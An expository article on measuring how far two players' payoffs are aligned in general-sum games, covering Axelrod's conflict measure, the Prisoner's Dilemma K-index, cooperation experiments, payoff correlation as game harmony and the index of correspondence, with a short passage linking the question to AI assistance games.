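# Measuring how far two agents' payoffs are aligned in general-sum games

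## Games, payoffs and what a measure of alignment has to do

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on the actions of several players, which may be people, companies, states or computer programs. In some games all the players want exactly the same thing, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and both want to avoid a collision. In others, such as chess, one player can gain only what the other loses. Most situations of practical interest, from wage negotiations to arms races, combine shared and conflicting interests. Since the 1960s, researchers in several fields have proposed measures of alignment between players' payoffs, which express this mixture as a number.

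### Payoff tables and equilibrium

A table can describe a small game between two players. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's, where a payoff is a number for how much a player values that outcome. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each suspect can keep quiet (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect).

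| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the four payoffs are labelled with letters: T = 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) illustrates it with two internet users. Each chooses between correct software, which slows down when the network is congested, and faulty software, which does not. If both use correct software, each has a delay of 1 millisecond, and if both use faulty software, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one uses faulty software, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds.

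A player's best response is the strategy that yields the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. In the table above, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is therefore the best response whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

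Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available choice. Its value is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

### Four small games

Three more games, together with the Prisoner's Dilemma, cover the range that a measure has to deal with.

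The stag hunt is based on a story, told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, about two hunters who lose sight of each other. Each can keep after the stag, which neither can bring down alone, or settle for a hare. In the version here, a shared stag gives each hunter a payoff of 4 and a failed stag hunt gives 0, while a hare gives 3 if the partner is still waiting for the stag and 2 if both have gone after hares. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. A hunter's better choice depends on how far the partner can be trusted to stick to the stag. If the partner does so with probability p, the stag is worth 4p on average and the hare 3p + 2(1 − p), so the stag is better only when p is above 2/3.

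In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

Two drivers in a country without traffic rules play a pure coordination game. Each gets 1 if both keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise.

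| Game (first choice, second choice) | Both first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both second | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | both defect |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | both stag; both hare; each stag with probability 2/3 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | each heads with probability 1/2 |
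| Pure coordination (left, right) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | both left; both right; each left with probability 1/2 |

### The two extremes and the games between them

Pure coordination is a common-payoff game, meaning that the two players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Matching pennies is a constant-sum game because the payoffs in each cell add up to the same total. Here that total is zero, so the game is usually called zero-sum. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that the constant-sum property is useful mainly for two players. With three or more, it is little indication of conflict, because any game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoff cancels the sum of the others'.

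The economist Thomas Schelling thought that game theorists had spent too long on constant-sum games. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's background paper on the 2005 economics award, which Schelling shared, almost all decisions involving several people "contain a mixture of conflicting and common interests". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) illustrated the range of games with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, the game is zero-sum. If both win whenever they get off at the same station, it is pure coordination. If both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty at another, they both want to meet but disagree about where. Schelling called this a mixed-motive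 game.

Schelling also represented the classification geometrically, plotting each outcome as a point with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a falling line, and in a game of pure common interest, they lie on a rising one. In a mixed game, at least one pair of points slopes upwards and at least one pair slopes downwards. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt are both mixed games, but a measure of alignment would have to distinguish them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players agree about how to rank one of the six pairs of outcomes, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, they agree about three, since both rank the shared stag above every other outcome.

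Perfectly aligned payoffs do not guarantee a good result. When two drivers choose which side of the road to use, each driver's best choice depends on what the other will do. It is an equilibrium for both to pick a side by tossing a coin, but they then crash half the time. Schelling complained that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in a standard work of the time, had dismissed players with identical preferences as a trivial case and treated them as one person.

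### What the numbers mean

The payoffs in these tables are utilities, which are derived from a player's choices rather than from how satisfied the player feels. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive them from choices among lotteries, provided those choices satisfy a few consistency axioms. The player's best outcome is given the value 1 and the worst the value 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the player is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where the best payoff is 5 and the worst is 0, an R of 3 means that a player is indifferent between mutual cooperation and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of exploiting the other player and a 40 per cent chance of being exploited.

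Utilities differ from amounts of money. Someone should prefer an even chance of two million or nothing to a certain 999,999 if the numbers are utilities, but few people would if they were dollars.

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. If u describes a player's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. This change of scale is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It preserves the order of the outcomes and the ratios between differences in payoff, which are the only information the numbers carry. For a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the step from mutual defection to mutual cooperation (1 to 3) is as large as the step from mutual cooperation to the temptation payoff (3 to 5), and the two steps remain equal on every scale.

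This matters when we add two players' payoffs together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. Doubling the row player's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences, but mutual cooperation then totals 9, while the outcome in which the row player exploits the column player totals 10. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to receiving payments in several currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Without those rates, we can be sure that one outcome is better than another only if it pays more in at least one currency and no less in any other, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

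Whether there is an exchange rate between people's utilities is an old dispute. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes several kinds of comparison, including comparisons of levels (whether one person is at least as well off in one state as another person is in some other state) and of units (how large one person's gain is relative to another's). Neither comparison is meaningful if each person's utilities can undergo their own affine transformation. To compare units, and so to add payoffs up and rank the totals, one has to assume that the multiplier a is the same for everyone, although the constant b may differ. List accepts the view, standard in economics since the 1930s, that evidence alone cannot settle such comparisons, but denies that this makes them impossible. People can settle them by giving certain states of affairs a moral significance,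 or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. One convention List discusses, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, sets everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0. This is convenient, but in a game it makes the exchange rate depend on which outcomes are in the table.

The definition of a constant-sum game has the same problem. The essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* shows this with matching pennies. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 100 makes the payoffs in each cell add up to 99 or −99 rather than to a constant, but it doesn't change the preferences, and therefore doesn't change the game. The outcomes still lie on a straight line with a negative slope under any rescaling. Players are fully opposed if their payoffs can be rescaled so that each is the negative of the other, and they have a common payoff if their payoffs can be rescaled to be equal.

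Schelling had already recognized why the line must be straight. Two players who rank three outcomes in the same order still have a conflict if they disagree about whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the other two. Both extremes therefore have exact definitions that need no comparison between the players, unlike the points in between.

### The question and its conditions

The question arises in AI research because an influential model of how a machine might serve a person is a common-payoff game, which is one extreme of alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a person and a robot as players in a Markov game, which moves step by step through a set of states, and gives both the same payoffs. Only the person knows the payoffs. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities and has to learn, and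 the person has a reason to teach it because both do well or badly together. Researchers also call this an assistance game, and *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) classes it as a common-payoff game. The assumption of common payoffs becomes hard to keep when one robot serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that acts for people with widely differing payoffs and tries to maximise their sum. Those people may have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want, although they have less reason if they must first choose options they like less. A measure of how far payoffs differ is useful in games like this.

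In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to interpolate between common-payoff games, where the players' incentives seem maximally aligned, and constant-sum games, where they seem maximally unaligned. He asked what information one needs, beyond an arbitrary two-by-two payoff table, to compute a real number for the players' alignment, and what is wrong with the question if it has no good answer. Suggestions in the replies included the correlation between the two players' payoffs, and a comparison of what one player does with the best and the worst that player could have done for the other.

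The question was posed with some conditions on an answer, and others are natural to add. Later work on delegation games, in which players act on behalf of others, has its own formal requirements. The obvious condition is that a measure should give pure coordination the highest value and matching pennies the lowest. An exception is a game with the same pair of payoffs in every cell. It is constant-sum and, after rescaling, also common-payoff, so any value for it is a matter of convention.

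A measure should also stay the same when we apply a positive affine transformation to either player's payoffs independently of the other's. The sum of the payoffs fails this condition, as the doubled Prisoner's Dilemma showed. Someone with independent grounds for comparing the players' units may relax the condition, but the result then depends on those grounds as well as on the game.

Less obviously, the value should not depend on how finely the choices are described. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can defect with either the left hand or the right, and the hand makes no difference. The table grows from four cells to nine, and mutual defection now fills four of them. The row player's average payoff across the cells drops from 2.25 to about 1.89, although the game is strategically unchanged. Any measure that gives every cell equal weight can be distorted in this way.

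A measure can also give either one number for the pair or one for each direction. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the row player always cooperates and the column player always defects, the row player gives the column player the best payoff in the table and gets the worst in return. Turner thought a measure should be able to show that one player is aligned with another who is not aligned in return. The payoffs alone cannot show this here, because the game looks the same from both sides and the players differ only in what they do. A directed measure of this game therefore needs their strategies as an input, and describes their conduct as well as their incentives. A symmetric measure can do without the strategies, but it gives the exploiter and the exploited the same score.

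Meeting these conditions doesn't ensure that a measure is useful. It must also predict something of interest, such as whether the players will cooperate, whether one can believe what the other says, whether they will settle into a stable pattern as they learn, or whether one can safely leave a decision to the other. The stag hunt shows how hard this may be even in a small game. Two hunters share a stag if they trust each other and go home with hares if they don't. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so any measure that uses only payoffs has the same value.

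## Indices for bargaining and for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two of the oldest measures of alignment each apply to one kind of situation. In 1967 Robert Axelrod published a measure of conflict of interest between two people who are bargaining. At about the same time, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah devised an index of how favourable a given Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperation. Both measures depend only on the payoffs, and experimenters have since compared both with how people behave.

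### Axelrod's measure of conflict

In a bargaining problem, two players can have any available outcome they both agree on, and they get a fixed outcome if they fail to agree. Axelrod rescaled each player's payoffs so that the no-agreement payoff is 0 and the best payoff is 1. Each pair of demands is then a point in the unit square. He defined the conflict of interest as the area of the region where no agreement gives both players at least what they demand.

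Suppose two people have to share 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of a prize. The best agreements lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which leaves half of the square out of reach, so the conflict is 0.5. Now suppose they have to share a boat and a piano. For one of them the boat makes up 80 per cent of the total value, and for the other the piano does. If each takes the preferred item, both get 0.8. If they can also draw lots for an item, the best agreements lie on two straight segments, from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.8) and from there to (0, 1). The part of the square out of reach is now two triangles, each with an area of 0.1, so the conflict is 0.2.

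The calculation starts by rescaling each player's payoffs, so their original units don't matter. The measure also treats the players alike, so it gives one number for the pair. Its value depends heavily on whether the players can draw lots. If two people want the same indivisible object and one of them must simply be awarded it, their conflict is 1, because no point inside the square is feasible. If they can toss a coin for it, the conflict falls to 0.5.

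Both pure coordination and the stag hunt have a conflict of 0, because one outcome gives both players their best payoff. In matching pennies, neither player can average more than 0 without pushing the other below 0, so the whole square is unattainable and the conflict is 1. The index therefore scores the extremes correctly, but it gives the stag hunt the same score as pure coordination, even though both hunters may end up with hares instead of the stag.

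Axelrod expected that more conflict of interest would make what he called conflictful behaviour more likely. Hausken points out in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (2007) that Axelrod never defined such behaviour in general. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which Axelrod extended the idea, it obviously means defection.

The conflict score of a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what counts as a player's best payoff. In the example dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), each player can secure 1 by defecting, so 1 is a natural no-agreement payoff. If the best payoff is 5, the players' possible demands fill a square with sides of length 4. Mutual cooperation can meet the demands in a square with sides of length 2, which is a quarter of the area, so the conflict score is 0.75. But a player gets 5 only if the other accepts 0, which nobody would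 do when refusing yields 1. If we count only payoffs the other player would accept, and leave out lotteries, the best payoff is 3. Both players can get 3 at once, so the conflict score is 0.

In a similar example from Hausken, two players can agree on payoffs of 4 and 3 or of 3 and 4, and get 1 and 2 if they do not agree. The conflict is 1/6. Hausken then adds one outcome that gives the first player 6 and another that gives the second player 5, each leaving the other player no better off than without an agreement. The conflict rises to 2/3, although neither added outcome is an equilibrium and neither player can make the other accept it.

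### Bargaining experiments

Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, found that the measure was a good predictor of how long two people took to agree, but not of how often they failed to agree. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe the experiment's design and give the outcomes of two of its four games. Each participant played all four games in random order, against a different anonymous opponent each time, with a limit of eight minutes per game.

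The players bargained over lottery tickets. A player received $10 after winning the lottery and $5 after losing it or failing to reach an agreement. With only two possible prizes, a player's chance of winning is also their utility, whatever their attitude to risk, so the payoffs were the kind Axelrod's measure requires.

In one game, the first player could have up to 60 per cent of the tickets and the second up to 30 per cent. Both could have their maximum at once, so the conflict was 0. All 19 pairs agreed, 17 of them on exactly 60 and 30. In the other game, the two shares could add up to no more than 90 per cent, and the second player's share could not exceed 40 per cent. The players' maximum shares form a 90 by 40 rectangle with an area of 3,600. A triangle with an area of 800 inside it is unattainable, so the conflict was 2/9. Four of the 19 pairs failed to agree.

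All four failures fell in the second game, as the measure predicts, but this would happen about one time in 19 even if failure were equally likely in both games. Other experiments that Roth and Malouf report count against the measure. In one of their own, people divided chips worth money in four games whose conflict, by the same calculation, was between 0.3 and 0.5. Only 7 of 184 negotiations failed, and the failure rate did not differ significantly between the games. In a 1975 experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, 30 pairs bargained face to face over about a dollar. The conflict was again between 0.3 and 0.5, and every pair agreed. The comparison is rough, since the chip bargainers had twelve minutes and Nydegger and Owen's pairs sat at the same table, but it suggests that the procedure affects the failure rate at least as much as the conflict of interest does.

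The same experiments raise a difficulty for any measure that ignores units. Ten of Nydegger and Owen's pairs divided a dollar, and another ten divided 60 chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. If we treat money as utility, the second problem is the first with the payoffs rescaled, and Axelrod's measure is 0.5 for both. But the first ten pairs split the dollar equally, while the second ten gave 40 chips to the player who got 1 cent per chip and 20 to the other, so that each received 40 cents.

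Roth and Malouf found in 1979 that how players divide lottery tickets depends on whether they know each other's prizes. When one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75, and both knew this, the player with the smaller prize received on average about 35 percentage points more of the tickets. When each knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. People compare their gains when they can, and a measure that does not depend on the units of payoff cannot take this into account.

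### Interests and strategic position

Hausken's main objection is that Axelrod's measure describes what the players want but not how they are placed to get it. Consider a game in which each player can insist or give in. If only the row player insists, the payoffs are 4 and 3, and if only the column player insists, they are 3 and 4. If both give in, each gets 2, and if both insist, each gets 1. This is a version of the game known as the Battle of the Sexes. Its conflict, without lotteries, is

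(4 − 3)(4 − 3) / (4 − 1)(4 − 1) = 1/9.

If the deadlock when both insist gives each player 2 instead of 1, the denominator falls to 4 and the conflict rises to 1/4.

Hausken thinks the opposite, that a more harmful deadlock should produce more conflict. The worse a deadlock would be for the column player, the more readily that player gives in, and the more reason the row player has to insist.

The mixed-strategy equilibrium does not support this. When deadlock yields 1, each player insists with probability 1/2, and they deadlock a quarter of the time. When it yields 2, each insists with probability 2/3, and they deadlock four times in nine. Deadlock in this equilibrium is therefore more frequent when its payoff is higher, as one would expect from Axelrod's measure. But the game also has two equilibria in which one player always gives in, and payoffs alone do not determine which of the three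 the players will reach.

Hausken's own measure starts from each player's incentive to be stubborn. For the row player, this is the gain from winning multiplied by what the column player would lose by holding out instead of giving in. Dividing each incentive by the sum of the two gives shares s₁ and s₂, and the conflict is 4s₁s₂. The measure reflects differences in the players' positions. For example, if deadlock yields 1 to the row player and 2 to the column player, the shares are 1/3 and 2/3, because the column player loses less from deadlock. A serious drawback for a measure of degree is that the conflict is 1 whenever the two players are in the same position. Hausken accepts that this makes a dispute over a penny as severe as one over a trillion dollars.

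*Conflict, interest and strategy* (1996), an earlier paper that Hausken wrote with Matthias Mohr, argues that players with less compatible preferences are not necessarily more inclined to challenge each other, because their inclination also depends on what each risks by doing so. A single number for the pair also cannot show which player is in the stronger position.

### The K-index

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players' positions are identical, and defecting is always the better choice. Rapoport and Chammah's index, which Rapoport discussed in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (1967), is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, as a share of the whole range of payoffs:

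K = (R − P) / (T − S)

In the example dilemma, K is (3 − 1) / (5 − 0) = 0.4. K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a larger relative gain from mutual cooperation. Adding a constant to all the payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves K unchanged. Splitting defection into two equivalent moves, such as left-handed and right-handed defection, also leaves K unchanged, because K depends only on the four payoffs and not on how many cells they fill. When R + P equals T + S, K determines the correlation between the two players' payoffs.

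What K leaves out is easier to see if we divide the range of payoffs into three steps. From S to P is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, from P to R is the gain from mutual cooperation, and from R to T is the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Some researchers call the first step "fear" and the last "greed" when they express them as shares of the range. The three shares add up to 1, so

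K = 1 − greed − fear.

In the example, greed is 0.4 and fear is 0.2. If we change R to 4 and P to 2, greed becomes 0.2 and fear becomes 0.4, but K is still 0.4. So K is a good summary only if greed and fear discourage cooperation equally.

K has some theoretical support when the game is repeated. Grofman and Pool (1977), in *How to Make Cooperation the Optimizing Strategy in a Two-Person Game*, studied a player who matches the other's moves some of the time. They showed that the lowest frequency of matching that makes full cooperation the other player's best policy varies steadily with K. As a simplified case, suppose your partner copies your last move with probability m and otherwise does the opposite, and you choose between always cooperating and always defecting. Cooperating yields mR + (1 − m)S on average, and defecting yields mP + (1 − m)T. Cooperating is better if m exceeds 1/(1 + K),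 which is about 0.71 in the example.

The effect of the payoffs is hard to isolate in repeated games, because people may cooperate now to secure cooperation later. In *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (1983), J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth tested twelve payoff tables with three probabilities that the game would continue. The effect of the payoffs on cooperation depended on that probability. Games played only once with each partner avoid this problem, but few experimenters have varied the payoffs in such games.

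### Varying one incentive at a time

The payoffs in these experiments are sums of money, not utilities. A player whose utilities form a Prisoner's Dilemma does best to defect whatever the value of K, so people who cooperate in a single anonymous game must care about something besides their own earnings. The experiments measure how the amounts of money interact with those other concerns.

The economist Friederike Mengel compared earlier experiments in a meta-study of 2018, using three indices:

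- RISK = (P − S)/P, the proportion a player loses by cooperating with a defector
- TEMPT = (T − R)/T, the proportion of the temptation payoff that a player forgoes by cooperating with a cooperator
- EFF = (R − P)/R, the proportion of the cooperative payoff that is lost if both defect

Across 73 games between strangers, cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in RISK and about 2.9 points higher for each 0.1 increase in EFF. TEMPT had no effect.

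Unlike K, these indices change when a constant is added to every payoff. In the example dilemma, RISK is 1, TEMPT is 0.4 and EFF is 0.67. If the experimenter pays everyone 5 more regardless of the outcome, the indices fall to 0.17, 0.2 and 0.25, while K stays at 0.4. This matters when researchers compare experiments with different attendance fees.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that seven of Mengel's games did not strictly satisfy T > R > P > S. In 30 others, taking turns exploiting each other would have paid at least as much as mutual cooperation. In the remaining 36 games, the estimated effect of RISK was less than a fifth as large as in the full set and could have been due to chance. The effect of EFF was about the same size, though less certain because there were fewer games.

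Changing one payoff usually changes two incentives. Raising R makes cooperation more productive and defection less tempting. Raising P makes cooperation less productive and increases the loss from cooperating with a defector. If cooperation then changes, it is unclear which incentive was responsible. Gächter and colleagues point out that this problem affects several earlier experiments, including one by Gary Charness and colleagues that raised R and one by Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska that raised P.

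Gächter and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,993 people. In the first, 62 students played 15 different dilemmas, for which K ranged from 0.02 to 0.88. Cooperation ranged from 37 to 77 per cent. Only EFF had a clear effect, with cooperation rising by about 4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EFF, but the three indices were still partly correlated.

For the two main experiments, they designed eight games that covered every combination of high and low values of the indices. R was always 500 units of experimental currency. For the second experiment, they recruited 162 students in Nottingham and 160 online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play all eight games, without learning any results until the end. Three of the students and 39 of the online workers dropped out. In the third experiment, 1,609 online workers each played one game.

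| T | P | S | K | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.59 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.52 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.42 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.24 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.18 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
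| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.16 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.13 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Among people who played all eight games, raising TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 reduced average cooperation by about 9 percentage points for students and 11 for online workers. Raising EFF from 0.2 to 0.6 increased it by about 10 points for students and 5 for online workers. Raising RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 reduced it by 2 or 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

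When each person played only one game, temptation no longer had an effect. EFF still increased cooperation, by about 8 points, and RISK still made no clear difference. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice the temptation payoff when it changes from game to game, but pay less attention to it when they see a single table. This result changed their main conclusion. An earlier version, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), emphasised temptation and did not include the third experiment.

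The design varies the three ratios separately, but not the amounts of money behind them. In the games with low EFF, P is twice as high, so S must also change to keep RISK the same, and the amount lost by cooperating with a defector doubles. The lower cooperation in these games is unlikely to be due to this larger loss rather than to the smaller gain from cooperation, because changing S alone also made the loss much larger and had little effect.

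Participants also estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate. In the second experiment, those whose estimates were 10 percentage points higher were 4 to 6 points more likely to cooperate themselves. These expectations mediated 37 per cent of the effect of EFF among students and 23 per cent among online workers. But expectations also responded to things unrelated to payoffs. In the one-game experiment, most participants seem to have expected the other player to choose whichever option was labelled A.

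### How well K predicts cooperation

If risk has little effect and temptation has an effect only in some conditions, K gives weight to things that don't deserve it equally. Another pair of indices makes this plainer. The normalised gain, g = (T − R)/(R − P), is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, measured in units of what mutual cooperation adds. The normalised loss, l = (P − S)/(R − P), is the cost of cooperating with a defector in the same units. They are 1 and 0.5 in the example dilemma, and in general

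1/K = 1 + g + l.

This formula weights the gain and the loss equally, but in their two main experiments Gächter and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the loss on cooperation. The gain reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, most clearly where EFF was high, and had at most a weak effect on people who played only one. An earlier experiment by T. K. Ahn and colleagues, which held R and P constant, also found that greed (the gain) reduced cooperation more than fear (the loss) did.

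K nevertheless predicted cooperation in all three experiments. A 0.1 increase in K went with a rise in cooperation of 4.4 percentage points in the preliminary experiment, 3.8 among students and 3.0 among online workers in the second, and 2.3 in the third. Much of K's success probably comes from sharing its numerator, R − P, with EFF, the only index that had a reliable effect throughout.

Ranking the eight games by K gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the students' rate of cooperation, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). For the online workers the correlation was about 0.6 in both experiments, which could be due to chance with only eight games. When Gächter and colleagues pooled all 24 rates in the table, K accounted for 26 per cent of the variation. Much of the remaining variation was between groups of people. In the game with the highest K, for example,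 49 per cent of the students cooperated, compared with 61 per cent of the online workers who played it once. A third of the students made the same choice in all eight games despite the different payoffs (a quarter always defected and 8 per cent always cooperated).

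## The correlation between two players' payoffs

K applies only to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Axelrod's measure needs a fixed payoff for failing to agree. A measure for any payoff table could be based on whether outcomes that are good for one player tend to be good for the other. The standard statistic for this is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The economist Daniel Zizzo proposed it in 2000 as a measure of what he calls game harmony.

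### Game harmony

Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, defines the harmony of a two-player game as the correlation between the players' payoffs across all the cells of the table, with each cell counting once. If a and b are the two players' payoffs in a cell, and ā and b̄ are their averages over the table, then

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

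In the example dilemma, each player's average payoff is 2.25. Mutual cooperation gives both players 0.75 more than this average and mutual defection gives both 1.25 less, so these two cells add 0.75² + 1.25² = 2.125 to the numerator. In each of the other two cells, one player gets 2.75 more than the average and the other gets 2.25 less, so these cells add 2 × 2.75 × (−2.25) = −12.375. The numerator is therefore −10.25, the denominator is 14.75, and r is about −0.69. The same calculation gives −0.03 for the stag hunt, −1 for matching pennies and 1 for pure coordination.

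Adding a constant to one player's payoffs raises that player's average by the same constant, so the deviations don't change. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the numerator and denominator of r by that number. So r does not depend on the units of either player's payoffs. It equals 1 only if one player's payoffs are an increasing linear function of the other's, and −1 only if they are a decreasing linear function. These cases are the straight lines in Schelling's diagram, so r identifies both extremes exactly. If a player gets the same payoff in every cell, the denominator is zero and r is undefined.

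For games with more than two players, Zizzo averages the correlations of all pairs. With three players, this average cannot fall below −1/2, because two players who are both completely opposed to a third must agree with each other.

Zizzo (2000) also considered two alternatives in *Game Harmony*. One is the Spearman correlation, which replaces the payoffs with their ranks. Every symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma then scores −0.8, however much the players gain by cooperating, because the ranks are always the same. The other is an inequality index, which divides each payoff by the sum of that player's payoffs in the table, measures how unequal the two results are in each cell, and averages over the cells. The example dilemma and the stag hunt both score 0.5 on this index, where 0 means no conflict, and both scores fall if 5 is added to every payoff.

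### The index of correspondence

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut had published a measure closely related to game harmony in 1978. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, explains it with the example of a couple whose apartment needs cleaning. The man rates the outcome 3 if they both clean, −6 if he cleans alone, 8 if she cleans alone and −1 if neither does. The woman rates the same outcomes 5, 3, 2 and −5.

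Kelley and Thibaut divide each person's ratings into three effects:

- Reflexive control (RC) is the average effect of a person's own choice. The man's rating is 5 lower when he cleans, so his RC is −5.
- Fate control (FC) is the average effect of the partner's choice. His rating is 9 higher when she cleans.
- Behaviour control (BC) is the average effect of both making the same choice rather than different ones. For him it is 0.

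The woman's values are 4.5, 5.5 and −2.5. The index of correspondence combines the two sets of values:

IC = 2(RC₁FC₂ + FC₁RC₂ + BC₁BC₂) / (RC₁² + FC₁² + BC₁² + RC₂² + FC₂² + BC₂²)

The correlation for this couple is 0.16. The first product, −5 × 5.5, is negative because his cleaning pleases her but not him. The second, 9 × 4.5, is positive because her cleaning pleases them both.

In a two-by-two table, the bracketed expression in the numerator is the numerator of r. The two measures differ only in what they divide by, and they agree whenever the two players' payoffs vary equally, as they do in all four example games. For the couple, r is 0.17. If the woman's ratings were ten times as large, r would stay the same but the index of correspondence would fall to about 0.04. Game harmony is an improvement because it doesn't depend on the scale of each person's ratings, unless there is independent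 reason to think the two people's ratings are on the same scale.

The three effects also help to explain the correlations in the example games.

| Game | Effect of own choice | Effect of the other's choice | Effect of matching | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperating) | −1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| Stag hunt (hunting the stag) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.03 |
| Matching pennies (showing heads) | 0 | 0 | 2 for row, −2 for column | −1 |
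| Pure coordination (driving on the left) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1.5 on average and raises the other's by 3.5, and this conflict accounts for almost the whole score. The stag hunt has a milder conflict of the same kind, since hunting the stag lowers a hunter's own payoff by 0.5 on average and raises the partner's by 2.5. But the hunters also both gain from making the same choice, which almost exactly offsets the conflict.

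Kelley and Thibaut distinguished the payoffs people start with from the payoffs they act on after considering each other's feelings. In Borden's example, cleaning comes to bother the partners less when they do it together, and the index rises from 0.16 to 0.61. The index can therefore be quite different for the same two people in the same apartment, depending on which payoffs one uses.

### Symmetric games and the link with K

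In a symmetric two-by-two game, r has a simpler form. Let R′, S′, T′ and P′ be the deviations of the four payoffs from their mean, and let SS be the sum of the squared deviations. The numerator of r is R′² + P′² + 2S′T′, which equals SS − (T′ − S′)². The denominator is SS, and T′ − S′ is the same as T − S, so

r = 1 − (T − S)²/SS

This is 1 − 25/14.75 for the example dilemma and 1 − 9/8.75 for the stag hunt.

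If R + P = T + S, the mean is halfway between R and P and also halfway between T and S. SS is then half of (R − P)² + (T − S)². Since K = (R − P)/(T − S), this gives

r = (K² − 1)/(K² + 1)

A dilemma with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, for example, has a K of 0.8 and a correlation of −0.22.

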